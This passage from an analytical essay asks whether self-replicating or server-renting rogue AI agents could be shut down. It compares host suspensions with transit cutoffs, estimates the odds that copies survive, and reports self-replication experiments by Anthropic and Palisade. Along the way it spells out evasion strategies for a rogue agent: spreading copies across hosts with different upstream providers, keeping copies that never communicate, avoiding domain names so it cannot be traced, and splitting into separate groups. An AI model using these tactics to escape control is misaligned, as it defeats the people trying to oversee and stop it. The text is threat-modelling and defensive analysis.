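So transit cutoffs can reach a quiet tenant by accident, but an accidental cutoff is hard to follow up. After McColo was cut off, researchers knew which botnets to watch for and noticed when the controllers came back. Nobody would watch for an agent they had never heard of, and if it had a copy elsewhere, that copy could carry on unnoticed. The agent's server might also come back online along with its neighbours', since a host can move its addresses to a new company, as Aeza did within days.

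### An ordinary host

A quiet AI tenant doesn't need a host that ignores complaints, so it is more likely to be on an ordinary one. Cutting off an ordinary host's transit would mostly affect other people.

In the earlier example, sign-up records produced a list on which about one customer in six was a rogue agent. Suppose the list has six names, each at a different host with 300 customers. The table compares three ways to act against all six.

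| Action | Lawful customers who lose service | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The hosts suspend six servers | 5 | It goes offline, and the host can preserve the disk |
| The upstreams drop traffic to six addresses | 5, or more where customers share an address | It goes offline until it gets another address |
| The upstreams disconnect six hosts | 1,799 | It goes offline, but nobody has secured the disk |

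Closing one account is clearly the proportionate response, and it also achieves more than cutting off transit. The host, unlike a transit provider, can disconnect the server from the network before telling the customer, then copy the disk and perhaps the memory while the machine is still running. These copies could show investigators whether an AI was really in charge, where its money is and which other servers it uses.

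*A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), by the security company Intel 471, warns against blocking a whole provider merely because it is associated with criminals, since cloud companies and other mixed-use hosts carry both lawful and malicious activity. The advice concerns phishing and ransomware, where the harm is easy to demonstrate. The case against disconnecting a host is even stronger when the tenant in question has harmed nobody.

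A cutoff would make more sense if the host had refused to act on good evidence, or if the agent had taken control of the host's own systems and no employee could remove it. Even then, 299 customers would need time to move their websites, and giving them notice would give the agent the same amount of time.

### Copies on several hosts

An agent with enough income could keep copies on several hosts. If each host independently has a 10 percent chance of being cut off in a year, the agent loses all $n$ copies with probability $0.1^n$, which is one in a thousand for three hosts.

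The hosts may share an upstream provider, however, and one decision there could disconnect all of them. Let $p$ be each host's total chance of a cutoff and $c$ the chance of a decision that disconnects every host at once. Then

$$P(\text{all copies cut off}) = c + (1-c)\left(\frac{p-c}{1-c}\right)^n$$

The last column below uses an invented 2 percent for $c$ and keeps each host's total at 10 percent.

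| Hosts with a copy | Independent cutoffs | Shared upstream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

If the agent's hosts share an upstream provider, adding more hosts barely helps it after the second or third. Hosts at the abusive end of the market could easily share one. Three of the networks that Recorded Future studied depended wholly or almost wholly on aurologic, so whether copies on all three stayed online would depend largely on that one company. Ordinary hosts have many more upstreams to choose from and often use several.

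The independent column overstates the chance of stopping the agent, because it counts cutoffs that happen months apart. A surviving copy could rent a replacement host in the meantime, which for a small model would cost about $1,500 a month at the earlier prices. If renting one takes a day, the chance that three independent hosts all lose transit before the agent can replace any of them is less than one in 20 million a year.

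Cutting off copies one at a time is therefore very unlikely to remove an agent that can pay for replacements. Someone would have to find all the copies and disconnect them at the same time. If investigators have an 80 percent chance of finding each of five copies, independently, they find all five only about a third of the time. They might do better, because the first server they examine could contain the addresses of the others, and a carrier's traffic records could show which servers had communicated. Copies that never communicate would avoid this risk, but they couldn't divide up work or notice that one of them had gone offline.

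### Media Land's customers after April 2026

No one has measured what AI agents do when they lose a host, but Intel 471 followed the customers of a large bulletproof host when its operator got into legal trouble. Alexander Volosovik, known on criminal forums as yalishanda, ran Media Land, the Russian host that Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned in November 2025. In late April 2026 a customer complained on a forum that Volosovik's service had been down for several days. A court record dated 30 April showed that a Moscow court had placed him under house arrest in a payment fraud case.

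The service used fast flux, in which a website's domain name keeps pointing to different machines that relay visitors to the real server. Intel 471 tracked 2,240 customer domains that had been active before the shutdown. Those domains used 179 addresses at 19 hosting companies. One company supplied 29 of the machines, and several supplied only one. Disconnecting any single host would not have taken down the whole service.

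| Customer domains | Number | Share of the original 2,240 |
|---|---|---|
| Active before the shutdown | 2,240 | 100% |
| Still active in June | 1,439 | 64% |
| Active and on infrastructure already linked to Volosovik | 1,156 | 52% |
| Moved to Cloudflare | 84 | 4% |

Intel 471 says about 80 percent of the domains were still operating on the old infrastructure, but that counts only domains active in June. The share of the original list is 52 percent. Some of the 801 inactive domains might have gone offline even without the arrest, and Intel 471 gives no normal rate of loss for comparison.

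Nobody withdrew any routes in this case, so it doesn't measure what a transit cutoff does. The servers apparently kept running while their manager was under arrest, either because someone else had taken over or because customers' existing arrangements needed no attention. The case does show that some customers were willing to use respectable companies, since Cloudflare was the most common new destination even though it carried a higher risk of detection. But Cloudflare relays traffic for sites on other companies' servers, so some of the 84 may have changed only the machines that relay their traffic, not the servers that host their sites.

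Intel 471 could count these moves because a website has to be easy to find. A phishing page earns nothing unless its domain name leads victims to the right address, and anyone can look up that address before and after a move. An AI agent that finds work on a freelance platform doesn't need a domain name. It logs in from whatever server it is using, and its clients see the same account after a move. The platform could notice the new address, but logins from new addresses are common. So the agent would lose fewer customers by moving than a website would, and investigators would have much more trouble tracing it.

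### Small models on household devices

An agent running on televisions or office computers has no hosting company. The device reaches the internet through a home broadband provider or an employer, and a transit provider could not disconnect the agent without disconnecting everyone else on that network. The broadband provider could still suspend that one subscriber or tell the owner to unplug the device.

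A public dispute over whether a useful model could spread this way began in October 2026, when the Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman described experiments with cheap internet-connected hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) predict that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves between such devices. In their experiments, a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) set up a working model on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

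They also split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, because no single box had enough memory. The boxes cost about $55 each, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 500-token reply takes about 21 minutes, and a day's output is about 34,000 tokens. That might be enough for translation that isn't urgent, but an agent that has to read web pages, plan and correct its mistakes would get very little done.

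For the copying experiment, the researchers built a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2 was the only downloadable model to complete the whole process, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It is much larger than the models that would fit on such devices. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, the smaller models' success rate at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent.

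Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the models, that they had been instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He concluded that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from The Register. It also notes that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to run it.

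These objections are correct about what the experiment demonstrated, and Zhou and Freeman concede much of this, calling the result an upper bound on real-world success. Their forecast rests on a rough estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. A small model that matched it in a test without passwords would still have to get into real devices.

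Anthropic expects such a program to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. If it doubled every three days, one device would become about a million in two months, provided there were that many vulnerable devices. To make the number fall, owners, manufacturers and internet providers would have to clean up more than about 21 percent of the infected devices every day. But this agent would not be a quiet tenant, because it would have to look for devices and break into them, and honeypots would have a good chance of recording it.

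### Tests on rented GPU servers

The research group Palisade tested copying between servers powerful enough to run more useful models. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, each agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine, install a model there and get it to respond. Qwen3.6-27B, a downloadable model that runs on one GPU, succeeded in 16 (33 percent) of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse the task. A larger Qwen model refused in 77 runs and succeeded in 9 of the other 47.

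In a separate demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to the United States, and successive copies continued to Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped it.

The targets were easy to break into. Each had one known type of flaw, no defensive software, and login details stored where an intruder could read them. The agents also knew which machine to attack. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable. Jamieson O'Reilly, who specialises in testing companies' defences, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

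Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence raised a different objection in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Watkins thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos would need too many resources to replicate itself. Other experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would generate a lot of suspicious traffic.

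Most of these objections concern breaking into computers, which a paying tenant doesn't have to do. It has full control of a server as soon as the host sets up the account. Qwen3.6-27B gained full control of its target in 28 runs, and 16 of those ended with a working copy. Claude Opus 4.6, which had to install a Qwen model because it can't copy its own weights, did so in 29 of 35. When a tenant copies a model between two servers it rents, there is no victim whose security staff might find the transfer suspicious. The tenant's difficulties are passing the sign-up checks and earning the rent.

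### Could a determined effort shut them all down?

Palisade director Jeffrey Ladish told The Guardian that soon no one may be able to stop a rogue AI, since it could copy itself to thousands of machines worldwide, Futurism reports. Anthropic advises making devices harder to break into but also preparing for a world where such programs are "here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

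The argument for this view does not require exceptionally capable agents. GPUs are spread all over the world, including gaming cards that no government tracks, and some hosts rent them out with hardly any checks. An agent could pay people to buy hardware or register a company. If it ran as dozens of separate groups with different suppliers and security methods, a mistake by one would not expose the rest. Police have struggled to eliminate networks of human hackers completely, and the agents could keep running in a country that declined to cooperate.

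Agents that grow have to spend more money, rent more servers and deal with more people, all of which leaves records. Governments could restrict the sale and rental of powerful chips much more tightly than they do now. Over the years the agents' hardware would wear out or become obsolete, while AI companies with far more computing power built better models that could help find the agents. A government effort on this scale would be expensive and would burden lawful customers, but governments might accept that if they were frightened enough.

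Technical defences also work against copies that spread by breaking in. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI-driven worm spread to an average of 20.4 of 33 machines on a deliberately vulnerable network in seven days. Removing the server it started from might not stop such a worm, because infected machines with GPUs could run the model for the others. But isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and fixing the flaws it exploits would block its routes to new machines. Those measures would do little about copies on servers that the agent had rented.

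Much of the disagreement is about whether success means eliminating every copy or keeping the number small. Eliminating every copy seems very difficult once an agent can pay for its own hosting and move between hosts. It looks more achievable to keep the number small, because that depends on how fast the number can grow.

Profit limits how fast paying tenants can multiply. If a copy costs $1,500 a month to run and earns $1,800, five copies make enough profit to pay for a sixth, so their number can grow by 20 percent a month. Hosts and investigators would have to close more than one in six copies each month to make the number fall. If each copy earned only $1,200, the number would fall without any closures once the agents had spent their savings. Judging by the business trials and the Remote Labor Index, most agents in 2026 would probably earn less than they cost to run.
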